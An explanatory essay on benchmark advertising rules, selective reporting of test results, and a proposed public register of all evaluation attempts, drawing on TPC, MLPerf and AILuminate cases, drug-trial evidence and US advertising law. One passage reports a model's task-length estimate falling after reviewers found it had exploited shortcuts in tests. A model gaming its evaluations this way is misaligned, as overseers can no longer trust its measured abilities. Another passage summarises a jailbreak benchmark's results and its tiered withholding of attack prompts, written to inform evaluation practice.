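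In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding a feature called "discrete transactions" to its database only to raise its TPC-A scores. Oracle replied that it had followed the specification, which did not mention such features. Shanley thought this reply had "some justification", and the TPC never ruled on the accusation. But in September 1993 the TPC banned "benchmark specials", which are features designed mainly to improve a TPC result and with no use outside the test. The ban took effect in June 1994, and by October Oracle had withdrawn all its results without testing its feature against the new rule. The withdrawal looks suspicious but doesn't prove the accusation.

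The council had also learned that removing a result after publication was too late, because the advertisements had already hurt competitors. In late 1993 it decided that a TPC-certified auditor must approve every result before publication. Candidate auditors must normally score at least 85 per cent on a written exam and then work under an experienced auditor.

*Database benchmarks* (Szárnyas, 2026) describes one way to catch a benchmark special, in which the tester replaces the table and column names in the test's queries with gibberish. A database that uses a shortcut prepared for the original wording will lose its advantage, while one without such a shortcut will run as before. The company being tested still commissions the audit, so the auditor has a reason to please it. However, the TPC decides who may work as an auditor, and competitors can read the full disclosure report.

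### What the TPC did not solve

In 1998 Shanley, who worked for the TPC, admitted that the "war" on benchmarketing continued and that many users and journalists thought the council had not done enough. The top TPC-A score had risen 111-fold, but real performance had risen much less. Part of the increase in the score came from vendors learning from one another how best to run the test.

The TPC also hadn't found a way to stop selective reporting. Shanley told Computer Business Review in the mid-1990s that vendors chose which results to publish. The council had discussed making them publish the bad ones, but "no-one has come up with a formula" for it. According to the same article, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which tests processors, required every company that took its test to publish the result, good or bad. But SPEC also sold the test on a disc, so a company could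 run it privately first and take the official test only if it expected to do well.

DeWitt and Levine wrote in 2008 that customers who repeated vendors' tests essentially never got the same scores. Vendors may have used special versions of their products, or customers may have been worse at tuning them. A full disclosure report helps an expert tell these explanations apart, but few customers have the expertise or the equipment.

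### MLPerf and AILuminate

MLCommons, an industry consortium, owns two AI benchmarks with very different advertising rules. MLPerf measures how fast computers train and run AI models. AILuminate uses more than 24,000 test prompts in each language to grade the safety of chatbots.

MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow companies to advertise results that MLCommons has not checked, as long as they put "unverified" next to each score. Only members and approved test partners can submit results for checking. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit any public use of unofficial results. A developer can practise on sample prompts or a full practice test, but may discuss the scores only inside the company.

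| | TPC | MLPerf | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results the owner has not checked | Allowed if marked "Derived from" and not compared with official results | Allowed if marked "unverified" | Not allowed in public |
| Details the advertiser must give | Date of the claim and a link to each result | Company, system, benchmark and version, with the source in a footnote | Grade, system, language, version and date of retrieval |
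| Permitted comparisons | Official results, with some limits | Compatible MLPerf results, with any differences stated | Official results for the same version and language |
| Penalties listed | Fine, press release, expulsion | Correction, public statement, ban on submitting, permanent mark on the result | None |

MLCommons does not explain why the two benchmarks differ. One likely reason is that a safety grade is harder to check than a speed score, which a doubtful customer can test on the same machine, and misusing a safety grade could do more harm. Advertisers would also be tempted to use practice scores, since a developer can keep adjusting its chatbot until it does well on the practice prompts.

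#### One advertisement under both sets of rules

Suppose Harrow, an invented company, sells a server with a chatbot already installed. It advertises:

> MLPerf-certified: twice as fast as Larkin. AILuminate-approved: safe in every language.

Harrow ran the MLPerf test itself and did not submit the result. Its server trained the test model in 20 minutes with 16 chips. Larkin, an invented rival, has an official score of 40 minutes with 8 chips. Harrow's chatbot got "Very Good" on the practice test in American English but has no official grade.

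To comply with the MLPerf rules, Harrow could write the following, using the benchmark and version from MLCommons' own examples:

> Harrow achieved an unverified score of 20 minutes on the MLPerf® Training v0.7 Image Classification benchmark using a Harrow Box with 16 chips. Larkin's verified score was 40 minutes, using a Larkin L8 with 8 chips. Both systems are in the Available on-premise category of the Closed Division.[1]

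Harrow must include the trademark notice and the source of the scores in the footnote. It must also state that MLCommons did not verify its result and warn that unverified results may use different methods. The footnote must be easy-to-read text, not small print inside an image. Customers can now see that Harrow's server was twice as fast because it had twice as many chips.

Under the AILuminate rules, Harrow must delete the second half of its advertisement. It can't even advertise "Very Good on the practice test". If MLCommons later tests the chatbot and publishes a grade of "Good", Harrow could write:

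> In American English, Harrow Chat 2.1 earned a top-level grade of "Good" on the English (US) AILuminate Official Benchmark for General Purpose AI Chat Model, version 1.0.[1]

The footnote would give the trademark notice and the date Harrow looked up the grade. Harrow would have to remove "approved" because it implies that MLCommons endorses the product, and "every language" because the grade covers only one. This is a large improvement, but the rules do not require Harrow to explain how many unsafe answers a "Good" chatbot may give, so a buyer would have to look that up.

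MLCommons also gives companies a place to promote their results. Its *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) collects statements of about 300 words from the companies that submitted results. AMD, for example, was "proud to announce its most comprehensive MLPerf Training submission to date". MLCommons notes at the top that the companies' views are not its own. Readers can easily compare the statements with the official scores, but a company that quotes from the document elsewhere may leave out the disclaimer.

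### Few public cases

Test owners have rarely punished anyone in public. The TPC fined Microsoft $5,000 in 2005 for unsupported claims about its database, according to a Slashdot post. In the best-documented case, Oracle advertised in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist* from 27 August 2009 that "Sun + Oracle is Faster" than an IBM system with an official TPC result. Oracle promised to announce its own result on 14 October. On 29 September, the TPC announced that it had fined Oracle and ordered the company to stop running the advertisement (*Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation for Violations*, 2009).

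Oracle's claim broke the rules because readers in August could not check it. That would be true even if Oracle had good reason to expect a win in October and the later result supported the claim. The council acted after IBM complained, according to techpartner.news' *Oracle fined 11500 over misleading ads*, and by then the advertisement had been public for a month.

eWeek's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* (2009) reported that the TPC fined Oracle $10,000. Oracle was then trying to buy Sun for $7.4 billion, so the money can hardly have mattered, and the publicity was probably a greater punishment. A TPC spokesman told eWeek that the council had fined companies before but had never chosen to announce it. Customers in those earlier cases may therefore not have learned that an advertisement they had relied on broke the rules.

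The fines are still small. TPC (2024), the council's current rulebook, sets them at $500 to $2,000 for a major violation, or $1,000 to $10,000 if the member had another major fair-use violation in the previous four years. In the mid-1990s, a single publishable result could cost more than $1 million, so a company that advertised a score without running the official test would have saved about a hundred times today's largest fine.

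#### NVIDIA and Intel

The TPC has even less power over companies that don't belong to it. In June 2020, NVIDIA claimed to have beaten the record on the TPCx-BB data-analysis benchmark by nearly 20 times. Seven months later, TPC's *NVIDIA Violates the Transaction Processing Performance Council’s Fair Use Policy* (2021) rejected the claim because NVIDIA had compared results from an altered test with official ones. The TPC could not suspend NVIDIA's voting rights or remove its scores, because NVIDIA was not a member and had no official results.

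Datanami's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021) describes the changes. The official test has three parts: loading the data, running 30 queries one after another, and running several series of queries at once. According to Chris Elford, who chaired the TPC's committee for this benchmark, NVIDIA seemed to have counted only the second part. It had also rewritten the queries in another programming language. If each part took an hour and only the second became 20 times faster, the total time would fall only from 3 hours to 2 hours and 3 minutes. NVIDIA may have been much faster on the other parts too, but its figure did not show this.

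NVIDIA replied that it had changed the test so that it could run on its graphics chips, and that the figures accurately reflected the benefit of using them. It was working with the TPC on an official result. Elford said that NVIDIA's test "would have been fine" if the company had explained the differences. According to a short guide from the TPC, a researcher can do this just by writing "Query derived from TPC-DS Query 14" instead of "TPC-DS Query 14". But NVIDIA would also have had to drop its comparison with the record, which was the most attractive part of its announcement.

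SPEC took action on a much larger scale against results that used an Intel compiler. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. In a note on one of these results, SPEC (2023) says that the compiler specifically improved the performance of one program in the test. According to TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*, SPEC put this warning on more than 2,600 results because the compiler used advance knowledge of that program. Anyone who looks up one of these scores can now see the warning, but customers who already bought a server because of its score may never check the score again.

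MLCommons does not appear to have publicly reprimanded anyone under either set of rules. This doesn't show that every advertiser complies, because under the MLPerf rules MLCommons first asks the company privately to fix the problem. The company must then take down the material within three business days. Quick private corrections help customers who haven't yet seen the advertisement. MLCommons could also publish a yearly count of complaints and corrections, so that outsiders could judge how often companies break the rules without anyone being embarrassed over a small mistake.

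### Competitors as referees

Critics have long called the TPC a "vendor club". IBM made the complaint against Oracle, and Elford worked for Intel, which competes with NVIDIA. The members also write the tests. Szárnyas, who has helped run a similar council for graph databases and now works for a database company, says members join partly for "defensive reasons", to block benchmark changes that would put their own products at a disadvantage.

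Competitors can still be good judges of each other's claims. They understand the products, read the disclosure reports, and lose sales when somebody else cheats. IBM's complaint was justified even though IBM had an obvious interest in making it. A council with enough members is also less likely to favour one company than a vendor designing its own test.

The arrangement works less well when the members share an interest. Every vendor wants to keep its own bad results private, which is probably why compulsory publication is the reform on which the TPC made no progress. Members may also agree to keep a test that is too expensive for small firms. In the mid-1990s the computer maker Sequent spent about $6 million a year on benchmarking, which a start-up could not have matched.

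Customers, universities and consumer groups could provide a counterweight if they had votes, but this would be hard to fund. Szárnyas's council started with €2.7 million from the European Union and now has about €150,000 a year, mostly from members' fees. That would not pay for many trademark lawsuits, and a council that depends on fees has a reason not to anger its largest members.

Companies can also escape the rules by leaving. A test owner can't do much about a company that stops using its test and advertises figures from a test of its own. A slide from the TPC's early years gives its membership as 40 to 45, but by 2021 it had 20 full members. In *Industry Benchmarks and Competing with Integrity*, the database company Snowflake argued that benchmark races distract engineers from what customers need, and that the main database companies had largely stopped publishing new results. Snowflake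 was not a neutral source, because it had just done badly in a comparison by its competitor Databricks.

### When the rules silence a critic

A ban on publishing unofficial results protects buyers from exaggerated advertisements, but it also applies to people with nothing to sell. Suppose a university runs the AILuminate practice test on Harrow's chatbot, and it scores far below its official grade of "Good". Under the guidelines, the university may not publish that score. It could describe the unsafe answers without naming the test, but then readers couldn't compare its findings with Harrow's grade. A court might well refuse to stop a truthful critic, but a researcher who can't afford a lawyer may not want to risk being sued.

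The MLPerf rules are better for critics because the university could publish an unverified result. But someone who has not submitted results must wait two weeks after MLCommons releases the official ones before publishing their own. Companies can therefore advertise on the first day, when most of the press coverage appears, before any independent results are out.

Test owners have a reason to worry about hostile tests, because a company that tests a rival's database can tune its own product and leave the rival's on default settings. The TPC therefore has separate review rules for results on another vendor's product if that vendor has not given permission. The Linked Data Benchmark Council (LDBC), the graph-database body that Szárnyas describes, goes further. Under its "No hostile benchmarks" rule, which Green sets out in *Fair use of the LDBC trademark*, nobody can get an official result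 without written permission from the product's owner, so the owner of a slow product can block official results for it.

LDBC lets critics publish unofficial results if they make clear that these are not LDBC results, and it suggests wording for this. This is a reasonable compromise, since critics can still publish and readers are unlikely to mistake their figures for audited ones. MLCommons could similarly allow unofficial AILuminate results only from people who neither sell the chatbot being tested nor compete with it, which would keep practice scores out of advertisements.

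#### Licences that ban publication

Many database companies have used their software licences to forbid customers to publish benchmark results without permission. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, published tests in which Oracle's database did badly. He told eWeek that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, phoned the head of his department and said, "You have to fire this guy." The university did not fire him, but Oracle added the ban to its licences, and most of its competitors followed. People in the industry call this term a "DeWitt clause".

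Microsoft used a DeWitt clause for its database SQL Server. Brent Ozar's *The DeWitt Clause* quotes the licence, which required customers to get "Microsoft's prior written approval" before they disclosed any benchmark result to a third party. IBM was an exception and did not adopt such a clause. Open-source licences can't include one, as Cube's *DeWitt clause or can you benchmark a database* points out, so researchers may freely criticise open-source products but not their commercial competitors. Some research papers replace a product's name with one such as "DBMS-X", which gives little help to someone choosing a database.

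A DeWitt clause covers every test of the product, however fair, and the company that could lose sales decides whether to allow publication. MLCommons, by contrast, controls the name of its benchmark, so a critic who avoids the name can still publish a test. DeWitt clauses also help explain why vendors dominate the TPC. As DeWitt and Levine note, once outsiders could not publish, results had to come from the vendors.

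Some companies have replaced the ban with a condition. According to Small Datum (2020), by 2020 Amazon's cloud business allowed benchmarks of its services if the tester agreed that Amazon could test the tester's products in return, regardless of the licence terms on those products. Databricks dropped its own ban in November 2021 and adopted a similar term, which Olsson and Xin (2021), in *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*, call a "DeWitt Embrace Clause". Databricks had just set an official TPC record, so it had less to fear from comparisons than most companies. The change was still useful to customers, and the condition places no burden on universities, which have no database for Databricks to test.

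PlanetScale, another database company, has the clause that comes closest to balancing the interests of vendors and critics. Dicken reproduces it in *Transparency in benchmarking*. It lets anyone publish a benchmark of PlanetScale's finished products if the test is fair and transparent and the tester discloses everything needed to repeat it. The company could still dispute whether a test was fair, but it would have to point to a problem in the method, and others could repeat the test to see who was right.

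## Publishing failures alongside successes

PlanetScale's clause requires a tester to disclose everything needed to repeat a benchmark, but readers still can't tell how many earlier runs the tester left out. When the result is pass or fail, those missing runs can matter more than the published one.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose half of the products that flag urgent messages are good. On each attempt at the Clinic Inbox Test, a good product has a 90 per cent chance of passing and a bad one has a 30 per cent chance, whatever happened on earlier attempts. If 100 good and 100 bad products take the test once, 90 good and 30 bad ones will pass. A clinic that sees a pass can therefore be 75 per cent sure that the product is good.

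If each vendor may instead try five times and announce any pass, almost every good product will pass at least once. A bad product will fail all five attempts only about 17 per cent of the time (0.7^5), so about 83 of the 100 bad products will also have a pass to announce. The clinic can then be only about 55 per cent sure that a product with an announced pass is good, hardly better than the 50 per cent it would have assumed without any test.

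If the vendor publishes all five results, the clinic can judge much better:

| Passes in five attempts | Chance that the product is good |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 2 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 0 | Less than 0.01% |

Good products pass three times as often as bad ones, and bad products fail seven times as often as good ones, so each pass triples the odds that a product is good and each failure divides them by seven. The odds start at 1 to 1, so two passes and three failures bring them to 9 to 343, a probability of about 2.6 per cent. If it left the failures unpublished, this vendor could display the same badge as one that passed five times out of five. Even one hidden failure matters, because a product that failed once and then passed has only a 30 per cent chance of being good.

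Real attempts are rarely independent. If the questions stay the same and the product answers them the same way each time, a bad product that fails once will fail every retake. Retakes help most when luck plays a large part, as it does when a company publishes the best of several scores. *VERA-MH*, a free test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users, generates new conversations for every run, and running it on one company's model cost about $220 in May 2026. A company could run it 20 times for less than $5,000 and publish the best result. The *VERA-MH* paper concedes that unverified results leave room for cherry-picking.

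If a vendor fixed its product between attempts, it would be unfair to count all the earlier failures against the new version. But a vendor could change the version number and little else, so buyers need to see the earlier attempts and what changed between them.

### When the test is at fault

Test owners also have a duty to publish their method's failures: questions with wrong answers, faults the test missed, and cases where graders disagreed. Suppose doctors later decide that 10 of the 200 "urgent" messages in the Clinic Inbox Test were not urgent. If Sorrel had flagged all 10, its corrected score would be 174 of 190, or 92 per cent. If it had missed all 10, the score would be 184 of 190, or 97 per cent. That difference could easily change its rank among competitors.

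OpenAI did something similar for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real software. In 2024, it asked three experts to review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. In February 2026, it withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting progress.

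OpenAI audited 138 benchmark problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI had deliberately chosen the problems most likely to be faulty, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500 problems, and the true share may be higher because nobody had audited the rest. If the faulty tests rejected every correct solution, a model that solved all 500 problems would score 83.6 per cent, not far above the best score at the time.

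OpenAI also found that training data contained some of the problems and their solutions. This contamination raises scores while the faulty tests lower them. The net effect will differ between models, so no simple correction can fix the old results.

The company deserves credit for undermining a benchmark it had created and used in its own announcements. But the audit came 18 months after the benchmark's release, and the old announcements don't carry a warning. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reaches readers better by putting the label "Flawed" beside the benchmark's name. The page also says that Epoch AI runs only the 484 problems it has validated on its own computers.

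According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended. The faults again included tests that were too strict. Test owners should therefore plan regular audits from the start instead of waiting until scores stop rising.

A faulty test can also overstate what a model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, describes METR's estimate of the length of task that GPT-5.4 can complete, measured by the time a person would need. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Seeing both figures lets readers judge how much the result depends on the reviewers'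 judgement.

Disagreement between graders belongs in the report for the same reason. *VERA-MH* uses an AI model to grade conversations, and the model's agreement with clinicians is at least 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The clinicians' agreement with one another was also 0.77, and without that figure the model's score would look mediocre.

### A protocol for the Clinic Inbox Test

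The owner of the Clinic Inbox Test could deal with most of these problems by keeping a public register. The laboratory would open a numbered entry before each run, and the entry would stay public whatever happened next. For Sorrel, the register might look like this:

| Entry | Version and date | Result | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorrel 2.0, 9 February 2026 | 174 of 200: fail | 26 misses, 9 of them dangerous |
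| 2 | Sorrel 2.1, 2 March 2026 | None | Laboratory's server failed after 412 messages; nobody had seen a score |
| 3 | Sorrel 2.1, 9 March 2026 | 184 of 200: pass | 16 misses, 4 of them dangerous; expires after a year or with the next version |
| Correction to 3 | 20 May 2026 | 184 of 198: pass | Doctors reclassified two missed messages as not urgent |

#### Before the run

Each entry would begin with a preregistered plan that states the version, settings, pass mark and exclusion rules. The laboratory would have to post the plan before testing begins. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers represent AI abilities, shows what a detailed plan can include. The researchers registered their criteria for including papers, coding scale and treatment of missing values, and they listed their later deviations from the plan.

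But they report only that they registered the plan before posting the manuscript, which doesn't show that they registered it before seeing the data. A laboratory can avoid this doubt by posting the plan before the vendor hands over the product.

#### Counting and describing the failures

The denominator should include everything the laboratory set out to test. Suppose Sorrel crashed on 8 of the 16 urgent messages it missed. If the laboratory left crashes out, the score would rise from 184 of 200 (92 per cent) to 184 of 192 (96 per cent). A clinic would lose those eight messages either way, so they should count as misses unless the laboratory's own equipment caused the crash. The entry should give the reason for any exclusion and state whether the person who decided on it had already seen the score.

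A clinic can't learn from counts alone what kind of message Sorrel overlooks. The laboratory should group the misses by seriousness and publish some examples. In *VERA-MH*, the AI grader answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes-or-no, and each "yes" identifies a fault, such as failing to ask a user about suicidal thoughts. A developer can act on a specific fault more easily than on a score. But the grader stops at the first fault under each of five headings, so its list of faults is incomplete unless the tester has it answer every question.

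#### After publication

A dated correction should appear beside the original figure so that people who relied on the old score can find out what changed. Even careful researchers make small mistakes. The paper on Evaluation Cards, a reporting scheme for AI tests, gives the number of results in its collection as 101,843 in one place and 101,955 in another. If a badge has an expiry date, buyers know when to stop relying on it.

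#### What the register would miss

The register covers only the runs the laboratory controls. A vendor that has the questions can practise privately before an official run, as companies could with SPEC's test. The test's owner therefore has to keep the official questions secret and give vendors a separate practice set. If several laboratories offer the test, they also need to share one register, or a vendor that fails at one could start with a clean record at another.

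### What existing guidance asks for

Three documents from 2026 recommend parts of this protocol, but none is binding. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, drew up a long checklist from 52 papers on evaluation practice and built a website that displays what is publicly known about each result. OpenAI's playbook advises on testing its most capable models. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, offers guidance from government institutes for outside evaluators. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, *Best Practice* is the network's first document of this kind.

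| Part of the protocol | Evaluation Cards (June) | OpenAI's playbook (May) | International network (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion set in advance | Yes, with thresholds and decision rules | Not mentioned | Aims set in advance; preregistration appears only in the glossary, as best practice |
| Register of all attempts | No register, but logs of retries and a question about unreported earlier runs | Attempts and retries within the reported test | Records of settings tried and discarded |
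| Full denominators | Treatment of refusals and unreadable answers | Number of answers affected by refusals | Full logs, with the number of trials |
| Failure examples | Analysis of common failures | Disqualified successes | Review and sorting of failed runs |
| Reasons for exclusions | Yes | Yes, for disqualified successes | Yes, for discarded settings |
| Corrections | Yes | Not mentioned | Only for faults found during testing |
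| Expiry | Yes, with triggers for retesting | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The checklist for Evaluation Cards comes closest to the full protocol. It covers "file-drawer" risks, the danger that unwelcome results go unpublished. But evaluators may leave any field blank, and the website gives no grades and sets no minimum. Many checklist items, such as pilot runs, don't appear on the website because Reuel and colleagues expected few evaluators to have published them.

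So far most fields are blank. Reuel and colleagues collected results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. No benchmark had a link to a preregistration, and the median benchmark had only 10.7 per cent of the documentation they looked for. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' contained 16.6 per cent of them. These figures probably make evaluators look more secretive than they are, because software fills in most fields from existing databases, which may lack information that the evaluator published elsewhere.

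OpenAI mostly addresses a different error, in which testers underestimate a model by giving it poor tools or too little computing time. In one British test of hacking skills, a tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. This is a good reason to report the number of attempts, because readers can draw different conclusions from the same record. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts is useless to a customer who needs it to repair software, but it may be good enough for a criminal who wants to break into a bank and can keep trying.

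However, an evaluator could follow all of the playbook's advice and never learn how many other versions the developer had tested, or how many other evaluators it had hired. This gap happens to suit a company in OpenAI's position. OpenAI may have considered this information outside the scope of advice to evaluators, but only the developer can supply it.

The network has the best practical safeguard against accidental cheating. Evaluators often adjust their prompts until a model performs well, and if they use the same questions for the final score, it will be too high. The network tells them to set aside 20 to 30 per cent of the questions and not to look at them until the adjustments are finished. The price is a less precise result. With 50 urgent messages instead of 200, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a product that catches 92 per cent of them would widen from about 87–95 to about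 81–97 per cent. (The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a very large test can spare more questions for the final score.)

The network tells evaluators to keep full logs and read the transcripts of failed runs, but an evaluator could do both and still publish only an average. Canada's institute recommends more openness in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by members of the network. It says evaluators should publish at least the purpose, method, tested version, limitations and conflicts of interest, but it does not mention failed attempts.

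### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Nobody has yet measured how much a register would change the published record in AI. The best evidence of what happens without full publication comes from medicine, because drug companies must give American regulators results that they might never publish in a journal.

Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. FDA reviewers had judged each trial by the outcome chosen in advance. The researchers then looked for the matching journal articles:

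| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive against the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published antidepressant trial would have found that 48 of 51, or 94 per cent, seemed positive. According to the FDA, only 38 of all 74 trials, or 51 per cent, were positive. The drugs' average effect also looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. The drugs still beat placebo when the researchers combined all the trials, so selective publication had exaggerated a real benefit. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had held back the unpublished trials or the journals had rejected them.

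The 11 trials in the fourth column show that publishing a result is not enough if researchers can change which outcome counts. A register of AI evaluations would have the same weakness unless the pass mark were fixed in advance.

In 2022, Turner and other colleagues repeated the exercise for four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs, and had exaggerated the average effect half as much. Public registration of trials, which had become normal in the meantime, and greater awareness of the problem, to which the first study had contributed, may both have helped.

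Psychology has tried a stricter remedy, the registered report, in which a journal reviews the research plan and, before anyone knows the results, promises to publish the study. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles and checked whether each supported its first hypothesis. Ninety-six per cent of the ordinary articles did, compared with 44 per cent of the registered reports.

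Researchers chose the format themselves, so the 52-point gap does not measure the effect of registration alone. They may use registered reports for ideas they doubt. Of the 71 registered reports, 41 repeated earlier studies, and people often repeat a study because they suspect it was wrong. But replication explains only a little of the gap, since the 30 registered reports on new questions supported their hypothesis just half the time. Those questions may also have been riskier than usual, but they would have to be far riskier to explain the rest.

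Both studies support the argument for publishing failures. They show that people with an interest in good news can produce an almost entirely positive record without inventing any data, even when about half of the underlying results are not positive. The percentages don't transfer to AI, however. A drug trial takes months and costs millions, while a company can run a benchmark overnight, so AI companies have many more results to choose from. Many of those runs are also trivial checks that no buyer needs to see. An AI product may also change every week, unlike a drug, which stays the same from one trial to the next.

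The biggest difference is that no regulator has a complete file of AI test results to compare with the published ones. The operator of Chatbot Arena could come close to repeating Turner's study, because it holds the scores of private variants that companies chose not to release. It could publish the average gap between released and unreleased variants without naming any company.

### Objections, and disclosure in tiers

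#### Misuse

A full account of how a chatbot failed can teach people to make it fail again. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, had to deal with this problem. Their benchmark measures how well AI models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They tested eight models with 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then disguised by known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent. They divided what they had learned into tiers:

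| Who can see it | What it includes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Each model's overall grade and its loss of safety under attack; results by type of harm for all eight models together; scoring rules; the AI grader's error rates | Readers need this to judge the claims |
| Authorised auditors and researchers | Attack prompts and code, the models' responses, human judgements, the grader's settings | Attackers could reuse the prompts, and developers could train for the test |
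| The public in later versions, for most types of harm | Each model's results by type of harm | The present figures are too uncertain |

Publishing percentages but withholding working prompts is sensible, because a prompt helps an attacker far more than a percentage does. But some buyers still don't get the figure they need most. A charity choosing a chatbot for distressed teenagers, for example, can't see how each model did on self-harm. Maple and colleagues say such figures wouldn't be accurate enough, because they had only 24 requests for each type of harm and the AI grader still made too many mistakes. For weapons of mass destruction, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than the combined results.

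Tiered access also depends on someone independent using the restricted tier. So far, controlled access has included a review of the attacks by a member of MLCommons. A review by someone outside MLCommons would be more convincing.

The paper is most impressive in how it reports its own method's failures. Maple and colleagues left out one of their 12 attacks because the AI grader could not handle it. After the test, they also discovered that one of the eight models had written prompts for another attack, which may have made that model look worse than it should. They kept the result but worked out the largest possible error. With 11 attacks of equal weight, removing one can lower a success rate of R by at most (1 − R) / 10. If attacks succeeded 30 per cent of the time, for example, the rate could fall by at most 7 percentage points. They concluded that the model's grade would stay the same.

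They also reported the limits of their human grading. Nine people judged the same 40 responses, and their agreement on whether a response was unsafe was 0.88. It was only 0.54 on whether the response treated the harm as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave practical help. A single person then judged the other 819 responses. None of these admissions would help an attacker, but they give a buyer reason not to make much of a small difference between two models.

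#### Test leakage

Publishing failures can spoil a test faster than publishing random questions. The messages that Sorrel missed are probably the hard ones, which best separate good products from bad. If developers train on them, the remaining questions will be too easy. ISED also warns that developers can generate similar questions from the released ones, so test owners need to hold back a large part of the set, though experts still disagree about how much. The laboratory could describe each type of miss and illustrate it with a new message, then release the originals when it retires the test.

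#### Trade secrets

A vendor may fairly ask the laboratory to remove an error log that reveals how its software works, but not a record such as "three attempts, one fail, one void, one pass", which contains no such detail. If the vendor could have the failed attempt removed as confidential, it would have the same power as a company that can veto an evaluator's report.

#### Failures chosen for show

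A company that has to publish failures may choose harmless ones. Sorrel's maker might report that the product sometimes flags a birthday greeting but leave out the heart attack it missed. The laboratory should choose the examples at random. If 4 of Sorrel's 16 misses were dangerous, a random sample of 5 would include at least one of them about 82 per cent of the time. The register should also give the total number of dangerous misses, in case the sample includes few or none of them.

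#### The competitive penalty

If only one vendor publishes its failures, it may lose customers to rivals that hide theirs. This is a serious objection to voluntary disclosure, and a vendor can't solve it by being honest. The test owner can solve it by requiring vendors that use the test's name to enter all their results in the register, and by linking every badge to that complete record. Some vendors might then avoid the test, but they would have to sell without the badge.

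Good vendors would gain from such a rule. In the example at the start of this section, a good product has a 92 per cent chance of passing at least four times out of five, and a clinic that sees such a record can be at least 92 per cent sure the product is good, instead of 55 per cent. About 8 per cent of good products would pass three times or fewer through bad luck, but their makers could pay for more attempts under the same rules. A product that passed three of its first five attempts and all of the next five would have a 99 per cent chance of being good, even with both failures on the record.

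## What the law requires of test-based claims and of certifiers

A vendor that doesn't want its failed attempts on a public register can avoid the Clinic Inbox Test and advertise its own tests. The test's owner can't stop this, because its power comes mainly from its trademark and its members' agreement. Advertising law still applies to the vendor, as it does to anyone who sells a product.

### Evidence before the claim

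In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained in a 1983 policy statement that a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, whether or not the seller intended to mislead them.

A second statement, from 1984, set out the substantiation rule, under which a seller needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors including the cost of testing and the harm a false claim could do. But if an advertisement refers to a particular kind of evidence, as in "tests prove", the seller needs at least that evidence.

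The March test of Sorrel would support some claims much better than others:

| Claim | Evidence the maker needs | Does the March test supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorrel helps staff reach urgent patients sooner" | A reasonable basis, such as response times from clinics | No, it did not measure time |
| "Tests prove Sorrel catches 92 per cent of urgent messages" | A sound test on messages like the customer's | Only for typed English messages from adults |
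| "Independently certified: no urgent message overlooked" | A certificate and a test without misses | No, Sorrel missed 16 |
| "Sorrel 2.1 passed the Clinic Inbox Test" | The pass | Yes |

Even the last claim could break the law. If clinics reasonably take "passed" to mean that Sorrel missed nothing urgent, leaving out the failure rate misleads them about something they care about. An experienced buyer may not read "passed" that way, so the FTC would have to consider the advertisement's intended audience.

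The National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews American advertisements, also expects the evidence to match the claim. Protzmann's *AI Washing and the Law* describes how the division flagged Microsoft's productivity claims for its Copilot assistant because they relied on users' perceptions instead of objective data. If most users say they work faster, a company can advertise that they say so, but it has to time their work before claiming that they are faster.

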